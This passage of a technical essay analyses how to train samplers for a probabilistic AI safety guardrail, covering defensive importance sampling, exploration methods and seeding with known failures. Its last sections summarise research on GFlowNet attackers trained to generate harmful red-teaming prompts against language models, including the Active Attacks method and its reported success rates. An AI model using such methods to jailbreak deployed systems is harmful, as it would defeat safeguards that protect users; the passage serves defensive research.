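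The sampler's learned partition function also becomes less informative. Its ratio to P(D) is now Z(x) + c, so if Z(x) is one in a million, a 1 percent error in that ratio would be about 160 times as large as Z(x).

Keeping λ fixed requires c to change with Z(x), which is the probability the guardrail is meant to estimate. A rough estimate of Z(x) is enough, though. If the designer aims for λ = 0.5 and the estimate is ten times too high, the true λ is 0.91, and if it is ten times too low, λ is 0.09. Either way, at least 9 percent of the draws come from each part.

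Training two samplers avoids the problem. One learns the plain posterior, the other learns the tilted target, and the guardrail chooses between them at random with probability λ. This method doesn't need Z(x), and an operator can change λ without retraining. The plain sampler doesn't depend on the action, so it needs only one training run for all actions on the same data. The disadvantage is that the method requires a second network.

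### Arithmetic and geometric mixtures

The mixture q is an arithmetic average of two distributions. A designer could instead take a geometric average with weight w:

```
P(h|D)^(1−w) · π(h|x)^w  ∝  P(h|D) · s(h,x)^w
```

The geometric mixture is the tempered target with a plausibility power of 1 and a harm power of w. Its reward doesn't involve Z(x), which is a practical advantage. For the pump with w = 0.5, it gives the loose bolt 51 percent of the draws and the three kinds of crack 29 percent, which looks similar to the arithmetic mixture.

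The arithmetic and geometric mixtures differ when a harm score is close to zero. If the scorer gives the cracked rotor a score of one in a million, the geometric mixture proposes it about once in 3,000 draws, and if the score is exactly zero, it never does. A geometric mixture excludes any hypothesis that has zero probability under either component, whereas an arithmetic mixture keeps it if the other component gives it substantial probability. Geometric mixing is reasonable if a harm score of zero is always reliable, which is hard to ensure with a learned scorer.

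The geometric mixture also doesn't guarantee dangerous hypotheses any particular share of the draws. If they together have a posterior probability of one in a million and a harm score of 1, and everything else has a harm score of 0.0001, they get about 0.01 percent of the draws at w = 0.5. The arithmetic mixture at λ = 0.5 would give them about 0.5 percent, half their share under the tilted target.

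### Defensive importance sampling

Mixing matters even more if the guardrail uses its draws to estimate the probability of harm. The standard method is importance sampling, which weights each draw from q by P(h|D)/q(h|x) so that the draws can stand in for draws from the posterior. Without P(D), the guardrail can compute these weights only up to a common factor, so it divides the weighted sum of harm scores by the sum of the weights. This is called self-normalization.

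If every draw comes from the tilted target, the weights are proportional to 1/s, and the estimate is the harmonic mean of the drawn harm scores. This estimate depends heavily on the safe hypotheses, which the tilted sampler rarely draws. For the pump, about a third of sets of twenty tilted draws will include no loose bolt. If the other explanations turn up in their usual proportions, such a set gives an estimated probability of harm of 15 percent instead of 1.6 percent.

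The mixture prevents this because q is never less than λ · P(h|D), so no weight exceeds 1/λ. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) proposed including the original distribution in the mixture for this reason, and tried it on a study of a utility's oil inventory. The paper also showed that, at least for large samples, the variance of a self-normalized estimate is then at most 1/λ times the variance from plain sampling.

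His simplest test shows both the benefit and the drawback. The task was to estimate, from 40 draws, the 1 percent probability that a standard normal variable exceeds a threshold. The tilted draws came from a normal distribution centred on the threshold. The table gives the typical (root mean squared) error in percentage points.

| Source of draws | Distribution fully known | Self-normalized |
|---|---|---|
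| Plain only | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| Tilted only | 0.26 | 2.03 |
| 10 percent plain | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 50 percent plain | 0.36 | 0.40 |

When the distribution is fully known, mixing only adds error. The last column applies to a guardrail that can't compute P(D). There, tilted draws alone do worse than plain ones, and including 10 percent plain draws reduces the error by a factor of four. Hesterberg generally chose λ between 0.1 and 0.5, with higher values for harder problems, and found that the results weren't very sensitive to the choice unless λ was near zero.

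For the pump, the standard large-sample formula gives the number of draws needed for a typical error of a tenth of the true probability:

| Source of draws | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| Plain posterior | 3,600 |
| Tilted target | 1,400 |
| Mixture, λ = 0.1 | 600 |
| Mixture, λ = 0.5 | 310 |
| Best possible single source | 285 |

The best single source draws each hypothesis in proportion to P(h|D) · |s − Z(x)|, its plausibility times the distance of its harm score s from the average, Z(x). Deviations above and below an average cancel, so exactly half of this source's draws are hypotheses that are safer than average. An equal mixture of the tilted target and the plain posterior draws these safer hypotheses nearly as often, which is why it performs almost as well.

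This doesn't depend on the pump's numbers. Rainforth, Goliński and colleagues (2020), in *Target–Aware Bayesian Inference*, showed that for a non-negative score the best single source has a squared error of at most about 4Z²/N after N draws. The half-and-half mixture meets the same limit for large N. Its squared error is the sum of P² · (s − Z)²/q over all hypotheses, divided by N. Hypotheses safer than average add at most 2Z² to the sum, because q is at least P/2, and the others add at most 2Z², because q is at least π/2. So about 400 draws are enough for an error of 10 percent, however rare harm is, while plain sampling needs around 100 million if the probability of harm is one in a million. All of this assumes that both samplers match their targets exactly.

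### Two samplers and two sums

No single source can make the error zero, because the same draws have to estimate two different sums. Draws from the tilted target are best for estimating the sum of plausibility times harm, while draws from the plain posterior are best for the sum of plausibility alone. This is why Goliński and colleagues train a separate network for each sum and don't pool the draws. If both networks are perfect, a single draw from each gives the exact answer, because within each network the ratio of weight to sampling probability is the same for every hypothesis.

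Goliński and colleagues also tested the half-and-half mixture as a baseline. In their simplest test, they estimated the probability that a single unknown number, with a normal prior and one noisy measurement, exceeded a threshold. The mixture nearly matched the theoretical limit for a single source, but the two separate networks reached the same accuracy with about a thousandth of the draws. With five unknown numbers, the separate networks were better by a smaller margin and no longer beat the theoretical limit. They also did better overall in the cancer treatment example, although the mixture seems to have been more accurate for some patients.

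The mixture sometimes failed badly on very small samples. With two draws, its relative squared error in the five-number test reached about 10^18. One time in four, both draws come from the tilted network and lie beyond the threshold, so the estimate is close to 1 even if the true probability is one in a billion. Taking a fixed number of draws from each network prevents this, and He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, note that doing so never increases the variance. The draws can't be split this way with a single network trained on the mixed target.

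Separate networks can do worse than a single source on actions that are about equally dangerous under every plausible hypothesis, because their draws are independent. When the same draws feed both sums, an unlucky batch pushes both in the same direction and the errors cancel in the ratio.

Art Owen and Yi Zhou published a method in 2000 that recovers most of the advantage of separate sources from a pooled sample. In the pump example, when the posterior is fully known, each draw from the mixture contributes Z · π(h)/q(h) to the estimate of Z. The average of π(h)/q(h) over draws from q is exactly 1 because probabilities sum to one. Subtracting Z · (π(h)/q(h) − 1) from each contribution therefore leaves the average unchanged and makes every contribution equal to Z. In practice, a regression on the draws finds how much to subtract. Hera He and Owen restate the guarantee that the variance is no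 higher than if the estimate used only the draws from the best source in the mixture. The subtraction requires normalized probabilities from the samplers but not from the posterior, so a guardrail could apply it to each of the two sums without knowing P(D).

He and Owen also show that reserving a few draws for each source raises the variance only slightly. With two sources and 1,000 draws, guaranteeing each source at least ten raises it by about 1 percent at most, provided the estimate includes this correction.

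### Later work on known functions

Rainforth and colleagues extended the separate-source method to proposals that improve during sampling. In one experiment, the squared error fell roughly as 1/N² with the number of draws N, compared with 1/N for ordinary sampling. The proposals in that experiment could match their targets exactly, which a neural sampler over programs almost certainly couldn't.

Training a sampler that closely matches the plain posterior may be the hardest part. *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* (Owen, 2025) avoids the need for one. The overall probability of harm is the value μ at which the total amount by which dangerous hypotheses' harm probabilities exceed μ equals the total amount by which safe hypotheses' harm probabilities fall below it, with each hypothesis weighted by its plausibility. Owen uses a separate sampler for each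 side, then solves for μ. With ideal samplers, the error again approaches zero.

A guardrail would probably gain little from this, because when harm is rare, sampling the safe side is nearly the same as sampling the plain posterior. In the pump example, the safe side is only the loose bolt, which has 90 percent of the posterior. Owen gives no experiments and leaves open which approach works better in practice. He also describes a proposal by Branchini and Elvira to draw the two samples in linked pairs so that some of their errors cancel, which could help any of the two-sampler methods.

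### When the samplers are wrong

Imperfect samplers change the comparison between pooled and separate draws. Suppose the tilted network never samples the cracked rotor but samples the other four explanations in the right proportions. With separate networks, the tilted draws alone determine the estimate of the sum of plausibility times harm. They all give the same value, so nothing in them suggests an error, but the guardrail estimates the probability of harm as 0.71 percent when the true figure is 1.61 percent.

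In a pooled half-and-half mixture, the plain network proposes the rotor about once in 130 draws. That draw contributes 1.2 to the average, while no other draw contributes more than about 0.014. The estimate is noisy but correct on average, and the sudden jump when the rotor appears is a warning. I therefore expect pooling to be the safer default for a guardrail, although it's less precise when everything works. It doesn't help with a dangerous explanation that has a posterior of one in a million, because the plain network will hardly ever propose it either.

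Hesterberg's limit of 1/λ on the weights also assumes that the defensive part of the mixture is the true posterior. This held in his setting because he could sample the original distribution directly. A guardrail has only a network that approximates the posterior, and if the network misses a mode, hypotheses in that mode can have weights far above 1/λ.

Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann (2026), in *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions*, analysed mixtures of a learned proposal and a fixed, known distribution. They found that without the fixed distribution, for any number of draws there is some target on which the estimate is off by at least a constant amount. With it, their upper bound on the variance has one term that grows as the fixed distribution's share shrinks and another that grows with that share. These terms balance when the share is proportional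 to the fourth root of the learned proposal's mean squared error. The error would have to fall by a factor of 10,000 to justify a share ten times smaller, so a designer shouldn't reduce λ quickly as training improves. Their results concern continuous quantities, and their worked case uses proposals built by smoothing earlier samples, so the exact rate may not carry over to a neural sampler over hypotheses.

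The prior is a natural choice for a fixed part, since a program can often sample it exactly. The weights then have a guaranteed upper limit, but a very high one. Under the 2^(-L) prior, if nearly all the posterior probability falls on one 30-bit hypothesis, its posterior is about a billion times its prior. If 10 percent of all draws came from the prior, those draws would propose it about once per ten billion draws overall.

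## Choosing which hypotheses to train on

The target determines what the sampler should learn, but the training program scores only the hypotheses that the behaviour policy supplies. If that policy never supplies a hypothesis, no choice of powers or mixture weights can teach the sampler about it.

### What a sampler's own draws leave out

Suppose a sampler for the faster pump has learned four of the five explanations in the right proportions, but proposes the jammed relief valve once in a million draws instead of 6.2 percent of the time. If it trains on 100,000 of its own draws, there is a 90 percent chance that the valve never appears among them. Now suppose 5 percent of the training draws come from another source, which proposes the valve once in a thousand draws. That is still 62 times too rarely, but there is only a 0.7 percent chance that the valve is missing from those 5,000 draws.

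On-policy training uses the sampler's own draws. On average, it follows the gradient of the KL divergence that averages log(sampler/target) over those draws (Choi, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling*). We call this divergence the precision gap. It is 0.064 for the pump sampler, and would still be 0.064 if the sampler gave the valve a probability of exactly zero.

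Averaging log(target/sampler) over draws from the target instead gives the coverage gap. For the pump sampler it is 0.62, and it grows without limit as the sampler's probability for the valve falls. On-policy training reduces the other gap, which barely increases when the sampler misses a mode. The coverage gap requires samples from the true target, so researchers can measure it on test problems but a guardrail's operator can't.

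### Why the source doesn't change the answer

The trajectory balance loss on a path doesn't depend on which process proposed the path, so any source that gives every path a nonzero probability leads to the same zero-loss sampler, whether it supplies 5 or 95 percent of the training paths.

Methods that minimize the precision gap directly lack this freedom. They have to weight each outside path by its probability under the sampler divided by its probability under the source, and Choi and colleagues point out that these weights make the gradients very noisy. For the valve, the weight is about 0.001, which would cancel the benefit of the extra draws.

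A real network never reaches zero loss everywhere, so it may learn a distribution that differs from the target, as Raykov and Veiga note in *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026). The choice of training hypotheses then affects the result. Suppose a network is too small to distinguish two hypotheses and must give them the same probability, when the right probabilities are 1 and 4 percent. The loss squares the error in the logarithm, so training equally often on both leads to 2 percent, while training nine times as often on the less probable one leads to 1.15 percent. Similarly, a behaviour policy that favours dangerous hypotheses makes the sampler more accurate on them and less accurate on the others.

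### Random moves and flattened policies

The exploratory source with the least overhead follows the current sampler but makes a random move with a small probability at each step. It needs no extra network or memory. With a 1 percent chance of a random move and 30 moves to choose from, a hypothesis one unusual decision away from something the sampler already builds comes up about once in 3,000 draws, and one that is three unusual decisions away comes up about once in 27 billion.

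*Avoid What You Know* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) shows this failure on a target shaped like two concentric rings. A sampler with random moves put most of its probability on one ring and too little on the other.

A tempered policy raises the sampler's step probabilities to a power below 1. When there are only two moves, a power of 0.5 raises the probability of the unlikely one from 0.000001 to 0.001, which is the improvement needed in the valve example. The gain shrinks if there are many unlikely moves. With 10,000 of them, each with an original probability of 0.000001, nine draws in ten would take an unlikely move, but any particular one would come up only once in 11,000 draws.

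In a space of programs, most of these draws would be long, far-fetched hypotheses. Tempering plausibility in the target causes similar flooding but does more damage. Here the reward is unchanged, so the sampler still learns to give far-fetched hypotheses their correct, tiny probabilities. The drawback is the computer time spent scoring them.

### Replay buffers

A replay buffer stores hypotheses that the sampler has already built and reuses them in training. It needs only each finished hypothesis and its reward. To train on a stored hypothesis, the program runs the backward policy, which removes one piece at a time until nothing is left, and then computes the loss on the same path in the forward direction. A hypothesis that the sampler built once by luck can therefore contribute to hundreds of updates.

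*Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) compared several training sources on a hypergrid designed to trap samplers. The best cells lie behind walls with almost no reward, and a central region with a twentieth of the top reward draws the sampler in. The table shows how many of the best cells the sampler found with each source, averaged over five runs.

| Training source | 2 dimensions, 256 cells per side (2,601 modes) | 4 dimensions, 32 cells per side (1,296 modes) |
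|---|---|---|
| Sampler's own draws | 734 | 17 |
| Own draws with 1 percent random moves | 673 | 24 |
| Buffer ranked by reward | 2,165 | 120 |
| Buffer ranked by training loss | 2,055 | 47 |

The buffers helped a lot, although those runs also made twice as many training updates. On a smaller grid, the buffers found nearly all the modes but left the learned distribution more than twice as far from the target as plain on-policy training did. Random moves made little difference on this grid but did much better on a four-dimensional grid with 128 cells per side, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the larger clusters of adjacent modes there.

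A buffer can't hold a hypothesis that nothing has proposed yet. A buffer that favours high harm scores, like the one Lee and colleagues used in red-teaming, has another weakness in a guardrail, because each score applies to only one action. If the buffer for the faster pump keeps only hypotheses with a harm score above 0.5, it will hold the three kinds of crack and discard the worn bearing. But the worn bearing should make up 98 percent of the draws when the proposed action is to postpone the oil change. Ranking the buffer by plausibility and recomputing the harm scores for each action avoids this second problem.

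Choi and colleagues use a more principled ranking, weighting each stored object by its reward divided by the probability with which the sampler produced it, both corrected for the number of construction paths. They multiply this weight by an estimate of Z from the object's batch, so that batches from different stages of training are comparable. Sampling from the buffer in proportion to these weights then approximates sampling from the target.

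The weights can be extreme. If a batch of 2,000 draws from the pump sampler includes the jammed valve once, the valve's weight is 0.001 divided by 0.000001, or 1,000. Every other draw has a weight of 0.0151, so the valve would make up 97 percent of the replay. Choi and colleagues therefore raise all the weights in a batch to the largest power between 0 and 1 that keeps the effective sample size above 5 percent of the batch. Here that power is about 0.48, which reduces the valve's share to about 10 percent. With little or no such tempering, they saw mode collapse and sometimes unstable training.

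On four tasks that involved designing small molecules or genetic sequences, the weighted buffer had a smaller coverage gap than random moves or buffers with other rankings, though the difference was negligible on the smallest task. These tasks resemble building hypotheses more than the continuous problems that take up most of the paper do, and the gains on them were modest.

### Local search

Local search starts from a finished hypothesis, removes part of it with the backward policy and rebuilds it with the forward policy. The program keeps the new version if its reward is higher, or accepts it with a probability that depends on the two rewards. Repeating these steps refines the hypotheses before the sampler trains on them.

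The acceptance rule matters for a harm-tilted target. A search at "cracked casing" could propose "cracked casing and jammed relief valve" by adding one piece. The product of plausibility and harm is 0.0036 for the cracked casing and 0.0010 for the combination, so a rule that accepts only improvements would reject this step. The probabilistic rule would accept it about 28 percent of the time, if steps in both directions are equally likely to be proposed.

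Kim and colleagues reduced the coverage gap from 46 to 4 on Manywell, a 32-dimensional test distribution, by adding local search to a loss-ranked buffer. Their local search followed the gradient of the target, which doesn't exist for discrete hypotheses. Local search also needs a starting point, so it mostly finds hypotheses similar to those the sampler already produces.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

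Sequential Monte Carlo builds many hypotheses in parallel and shifts computation among them as they grow. Choi and colleagues build 2,000 at a time, using the sampler itself to propose each step. A second network estimates how much of the total reward passes through each partial hypothesis. Every few steps, the program weights each partial hypothesis by the ratio of the change in this estimate to the probability of the moves that led to it. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the program copies those and drops the others. It then runs the backward policy on the finished hypotheses and trains the sampler on the resulting paths, together with the sampler's own draws.

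The clearest test was a mixture of 40 bell-shaped peaks in five dimensions. The table gives both gaps, where zero is perfect.

| Training source | Coverage gap | Precision gap |
|---|---|---|
| Own draws | 3,157 | 5.2 |
| Own draws and uniform buffer | 3,267 | 5.2 |
| Own draws and reward-ranked buffer | 2,413 | 5.2 |
| Own draws and weighted buffer | 1,183 | 4.5 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, no buffer | 30 | 10.6 |
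| Sequential Monte Carlo and reward-ranked buffer | 3,038 | 4.5 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo and weighted buffer | 2.3 | 11.5 |

Sequential Monte Carlo with the weighted buffer nearly eliminated the coverage gap but doubled the precision gap. It reaches all the peaks but also produces many low-probability points. This is a good tradeoff for a guardrail, since spurious hypotheses are easier to catch than missing ones. Replacing the weighted buffer with a reward-ranked one brought the coverage gap back above 3,000.

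The method is delicate. On a 50-dimensional mixture, training with sequential Monte Carlo alone was unstable, and adding the weighted buffer made it only slightly better than on-policy training. Results also got worse with five or more rounds of outside samples for every round of the sampler's own draws. The tests on molecules and genetic sequences cover only the buffers, so they don't show how well sequential Monte Carlo works on discrete objects.

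Harm that appears only when several conditions combine is difficult to handle. Suppose a blocked vent and a stuck sensor are each harmless alone, but an explosion is certain if both are present. The partial hypothesis "blocked vent" should get a high weight because it could be extended to the harmful pair. But if the second network has been trained only on harmless completions, it will underrate the partial hypothesis, and the program will tend to drop it. After training on the complete pair a few times, the network can learn to rate the partial hypothesis properly.

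### A teacher that learns the sampler's errors

The teacher in Kim and colleagues' method is a second GFlowNet, whose reward is the error of the main sampler. It builds the same kind of objects with the same moves. For a path to h, let δ be the logarithm of the probability the path should have, R(h) · P_B(τ|h), divided by the probability it currently has, Z · P_F(τ). The square of δ is the trajectory balance loss. The teacher's reward is roughly

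```
[ ε + (1 + 19·u) · δ² ] · R(h)^α
```

Here u is 1 if δ is positive and 0 otherwise, so an object that the sampler gives too little probability counts 20 times as much as one it gives too much probability by the same factor. The small constant ε keeps the reward above zero. The program trains the main sampler on a mixture of its own draws, the teacher's draws and usually a buffer, and updates the teacher as the errors change. Once the main sampler is exact, δ is zero everywhere and the teacher's target becomes proportional to R(h)^α.

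A buffer ranked by loss can replay only errors training has already encountered. A teacher can generalize from those errors, since after learning that several related hypotheses have high losses, it may propose another like them. In the trap grids, training with the teacher found 2,453 of the 2,601 modes in two dimensions and 247 of the 1,296 in four, more than with any other source. In four dimensions, however, the teacher improved only discovery, and the learned distribution was about as far from the target as with on-policy training. On Manywell, the teacher reduced the coverage gap from 263 for on-policy training to 1.1.

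The power α determines how much weight the teacher gives to reward in addition to error. Kim and colleagues found that α = 0 worked better in the four-dimensional grid, finding 247 modes compared with 86 at α = 0.5, while α = 0.5 worked better on a genetic sequence task. For hypotheses about the world, α = 0 would be a serious mistake. The jammed valve, with a tilted share of 6.2 percent and a sampler probability of one in a million, has a δ of 11 and an error term of about 2,400. A refuted hypothesis with a share of 10^-12 and a sampler probability of 10^-20 has a δ of 18.4 and an error term of about 6,800. With α = 0, the teacher would favor the refuted hypothesis, although correcting its probability would make no practical difference.

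At α = 0.5, the valve's teacher reward is about 90,000 times as large as the refuted hypothesis's. But a space of programs may contain billions of refuted hypotheses, which could together outweigh the valve. An α close to 1 would limit their combined weight, much as keeping the plausibility power at 1 does in the target. Kim and colleagues didn't report results with α that high. A noisy harm score would cause a different problem, because the loss on a hypothesis could stay high no matter how well the sampler had learned it.

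The closest test to a harm-tilted target is a pilot by Kim and colleagues on red-teaming prompts, with the same kind of reward that Lee and colleagues used. Adding a teacher gave slightly higher diversity and success rates than Lee and colleagues' GFlowNet attacker. But the teacher version used harm powers of 20 and 50 and the original used about 12 to 17, so the two were trained on different targets. The target model was GPT-2, which is old and has no safety training.

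Kim and colleagues also concede that in a much larger space the teacher might collapse onto a few of the missing modes. On their largest grid, with about 70 billion cells, training with the teacher found only about 21 modes, though this was still the most of any method.

### An explorer that stays out of learned regions

Dall'Antonia and colleagues object that a loss measures a neural network's error and isn't on the same scale as the reward. A teacher that combines the two can therefore spend much of its time on objects the sampler has already learned. Their alternative, Adaptive Complementary Exploration (ACE), also trains a second GFlowNet, but gives it the original reward and excludes certain objects.

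The rule compares what the sampler currently gives each object, Z times its probability, with a fraction α of its reward. If the sampler gives at least that much, the object is off limits to the explorer. Among the remaining objects, the explorer should sample in proportion to R(h)^β. The loss that enforces this, called divergent trajectory balance, is

```
( log [ Z' · P'_F(τ) / ( R(h)^β · P'_B(τ|h) ) + v ] )²
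```

Primes mark the explorer's quantities, and v is 1 if h is off limits and 0 otherwise. When h is allowed, this is ordinary trajectory balance. When h is off limits, the logarithm is zero only if the explorer's probability is zero.

With α = 0.2 and β = 1, four of the pump's explanations would be off limits to the explorer, because the sampler already gives them their full reward. A fully trained explorer would therefore propose only the remaining one, the jammed valve. ACE weights the explorer's draws in the sampler's loss by Z'/(Z + Z'), which here is 0.001/0.0161, or 6.2 percent, exactly the share of the target that the sampler is missing. When the valve reaches a little over 1 percent of the sampler's draws, it becomes off limits too, and the sampler's own draws are then enough to correct the remaining shortfall. ACE leaves the sampler's target unchanged, unlike methods that lower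 the reward of harms already found.

Dall'Antonia and colleagues prove that if both networks have collapsed onto the same region, the explorer's average gradient pushes it out of that region. The push can be very weak, because with the usual softmax output its size is roughly proportional to the probability the explorer still assigns outside the region. An explorer that assigns a probability of one in a million there hardly moves. Random moves are therefore still important, and one experiment gave the explorer a random component of 30 percent.

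The task in that experiment was to design antimicrobial peptides of up to ten amino acids, with about 10^13 candidates. ACE found roughly ten times as many distinct peptides with a predicted success rate of at least 95 percent as the alternatives, including a teacher and random moves. This result measures discovery and doesn't show that the sampler drew the peptides in the right proportions. ACE also came closest to the target on a small grid and two other small test distributions, where the researchers could check the proportions.

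Two settings would need care in a guardrail. Dall'Antonia and colleagues used β = 0.25 on every task except the peptides, and at that power the explorer would mostly sample far-fetched hypotheses. They also use a single backward path to judge whether an object is off limits. A hypothesis that can be built in thousands of orders could look well covered on one path while the sampler neglects the others.

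### The case for on-policy training

All these sources add components to training, and some can destabilize it. Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* that a better learning rule lets a sampler learn much more from its own draws. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) draws a batch from the current policy, estimates how much better each chosen move was than the policy's average, and updates the policy several times on that batch. A clipping rule limits how much each update can gain from changing the probability of a move.

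PPO did poorly in the 2021 GFlowNet paper. According to Zykova-Myzina and colleagues, its objective lacked two terms, so its optimal policy would produce only the single best object. The first is a reward at each step equal to the logarithm of the backward probability, which corrects for the number of orders in which an object can be built. The second is an entropy term with a weight of exactly 1. Ent-PPO, their version with both terms, has the proportional target as its optimum.

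Ent-PPO matched or beat trajectory balance and four other methods on problems ranging from hypergrids to molecular graphs. On a molecule design task, it had the smallest coverage gap, and it still led when the other methods also made several updates per batch. Its lead was largest on the largest problem.

Ent-PPO's most useful property for a guardrail is that it doesn't need a learned Z. Trajectory balance learns inefficiently while its estimate of Z is wrong, and a harm-tilted sampler needs a different Z for every action. Ent-PPO does learn an estimate of the expected return from each partial object, but errors in that estimate mostly add noise, plus some bias that depends on a setting, and don't change the objective.

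None of this supplies a hypothesis that the sampler doesn't propose. If a batch doesn't contain the jammed valve, eight updates on it provide no more information about the valve than one. The compared methods differ in their training rules, and none uses a teacher or sequential Monte Carlo, so the results don't show that on-policy training can replace exploration. PPO also can't easily learn from outside hypotheses, because it has to weight each move by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that drew it. A sensible approach would be to train with trajectory balance and outside sources until the sampler covers the known modes, then switch to Ent-PPO to improve their proportions. The second stage would need checks that no rare mode disappears again.

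### Seeding with catastrophes that people have described

Accident reports, fault catalogues and hazard analyses already describe many ways things can go wrong. Seeding adds these to the training data without waiting for a sampler to find them.

The first step is to translate each description into the sampler's hypothesis language, in enough detail for a program to compute its prior, likelihood and harm score. The program then undoes the construction one step at a time. For "cracked casing and jammed relief valve", it removes one of the two faults at random, then the other. Reversing these steps gives a training path that the sampler would almost never have produced itself.

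If the sampler's one-in-a-million probability is split evenly between the two orders, the forward probability is 0.0000005 and the backward probability is 0.5. With a Z of 0.0151 and a reward of 0.001, the ratio inside the logarithm is about 0.000015, which gives this path a large loss of about 123. Each update raises the probability of the moves that lead to the valve, until the sampler proposes the valve on its own.

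Adding a seed to the training data doesn't change its reward, which comes from the prior, the data and the harm score, so the sampler still learns to give a refuted conspiracy theory almost no probability. But refuted seeds can disrupt training. If the logarithm of a seed's reward is −500 and the sampler's log probability for it is −50, the loss is about 200,000, or 1,600 times the loss for a jammed valve. Scoring the seeds first and removing those with extremely low rewards solves this.

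The number of seeds also matters. If 5 percent of 100,000 training draws come from a list of 50,000 seeds, at least nine in ten seeds won't appear. The program could rank the seeds by plausibility times harm, but it would have to redo the ranking for each training action.

### Would the sampler miss only what people miss?

Bengio recommends sampling from a more exploratory model as well as the current one, and also argues for including human theories. If the AI's hypotheses can be translated into natural language and back, every theory in the human record can become a candidate explanation, and the data would rule out the bad ones. The posterior could still miss some modes, but only those for theories that humans also miss. If any plausible human theory predicted harm from an action, the AI's posterior would include that prediction.

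Under a prior that favours short descriptions, human theories have an advantage too, because a hypothesis can refer to a published theory instead of spelling it out. Identifying one entry in a catalogue of ten million theories takes about 23 bits, while spelling out the theory might take hundreds. Every doomsday story in the catalogue gets the same advantage. The data will rule out the stories that make false predictions, but a story that predicts only a future disaster will survive, and the harm-tilted sampler will favour it.

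The argument holds only if the network retains what it has learned. Training on a seed corrects the sampler, but a network of limited size may later give that seed too little probability again. This is easy to check, at least for the seeds. The program can run the backward policy from each seed, divide the forward probability of the path by its backward probability, and compare the result with what the target requires. Choi and colleagues use this one-path estimate to evaluate their samplers. It is noisy when a sampler is far from its target, so several paths per seed would be better.

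There is a larger gap between the theories people have written down and the theories they could come up with. Bengio defines the best available hypothesis as one that a human could conceive by combining pieces of existing theories. Including the human record covers the pieces and combinations already described. But an engineer thinking about a particular pump may combine pieces in a way that no document describes, and a seeded sampler could still miss that combination. The claim that the sampler misses "only what humans also miss" is therefore true of what people have recorded, but not necessarily of what an attentive person would notice.

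Bengio's partial reply is that the same posterior both chooses and rejects actions, so any theory the AI could use to plan harm would also be available to predict that harm. This covers deliberate use of a theory, but not accidents in which an action chosen for an ordinary reason sets off a mechanism the system has never considered. It also doesn't apply if the guardrail checks a separate agent, which may have theories that the guardrail lacks.

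Combining the seeds would close some of the gap. Suppose a plant has 200 known faults and scoring a hypothesis takes one second. Scoring all 19,900 pairs would take under six hours, all 1.3 million triples about 15 days, and all combinations of five about 80 years. For combinations too large to score exhaustively, the guardrail has to rely on a sampler that generalizes from smaller ones, with local search or a teacher used to choose which larger ones to try.

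## Which harmful modes are found and how to tell

The harm tilt raises the reward of dangerous explanations above that of safe ones, but it doesn't make all dangerous explanations equally easy to find. Suppose a sampler builds explanations of the pump's vibration from a list of 200 possible faults, and before training it chooses every move with equal probability. It proposes a given single fault about once in 40,000 draws and a given pair about once in 4 million. The cracked rotor therefore turns up about 100 times as often as the cracked casing with a jammed relief valve, and it also has nine times the reward. Training soon teaches the sampler to propose the rotor alone or the casing alone. As it learns to stop after "cracked casing", it becomes less likely to add the jammed valve.

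*Boosted GFlowNets* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes how this imbalance reinforces itself. Training fits the easily reached hypotheses first, and the sampler then draws them more and more often. The hard ones appear so rarely that their losses barely affect the average. A replay buffer filled from the same draws can make this worse. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) attributes mode collapse in language-model GFlowNets partly to replay that keeps reinforcing a tiny part of the search space.

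Teachers and novelty-seeking policies counter the imbalance by changing where the training draws come from. Another approach is to change what earns a reward.

### Active Attacks

Yun and colleagues took the second approach with red-teaming prompts. Their reward is the prompt's likelihood under a reference model times exp(10s), where s is the average probability that the tested model's response is harmful, so it is the exponential tilt with β = 10. They trained a GFlowNet with this reward, then refit it on the prompts it had found and stored, as Lee and colleagues had done. It generated effective prompts, but the examples in the paper are all in one harm category, privacy.

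Active Attacks trains the attacker for 5,000 steps and pauses every 1,000. At each pause, the program has the tested model write a refusal to each successful prompt collected so far and trains it on those refusals. The attacker then no longer earns reward for the harms it has already found. The program also resets the attacker to its starting weights and empties its replay buffer, so that it doesn't keep producing variants of earlier prompts. A separate collection keeps the successful prompts from every round, and the final attacker learns from all of them.

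To compare the two attackers, Yun and colleagues trained one copy of the tested model to refuse the plain GFlowNet's prompts and another to refuse those from Active Attacks. They then attacked each copy with the other attacker's prompts. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28 percent of the time against the first copy, and the GFlowNet succeeded 0.07 percent of the time against the second. The paper's headline gain of about 440 times is the ratio of these two rates. The rates measure attacks in opposite directions, although the abstract presents them as an improvement from 0.07 to 31.28 percent.

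The ratio of Active Attacks' 31.28 percent success rate to the GFlowNet's 0.07 percent is unreliable. If each test used 1,024 prompts, as the training sets did, 0.07 percent over three runs is about two prompts. The 31.28 percent has a standard deviation of 25.52 points across those runs. Both figures come from one of the four tested models. Averaged over all four, the success rates are 28.14 and 0.24 percent, a ratio of about 117. On Llama 3.2 the ratio is undefined because none of the GFlowNet's prompts succeeded. Active Attacks still had a much higher success rate on every model.

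The defence rate is the share of attack prompts that a model handles safely after this training. It averaged 91.00 percent across the four models and six attack methods after training on the GFlowNet's prompts, and 99.71 percent after training on prompts from Active Attacks. Two of the six methods hardly work even on models without this training, which raises every average. Without those two methods, the rates are about 87 and 99.7 percent.

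The periodic retraining added 1 hour 18 minutes (about 6 percent) to a run of 22 hours 34 minutes. Both attackers scored the same number of prompts.

Yun and colleagues' search covered only 6 of the 11 harm categories that the classifier recognizes. The diversity of the prompts stopped rising after about five rounds, and they conclude that a few rounds are enough. But when they used a different small model to attack the same tested model, it produced a prompt in a category outside those six. The first search had therefore missed at least one kind of harm that could be found, so a plateau in diversity is weak evidence that a search is complete.

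### Discounting catastrophes already found

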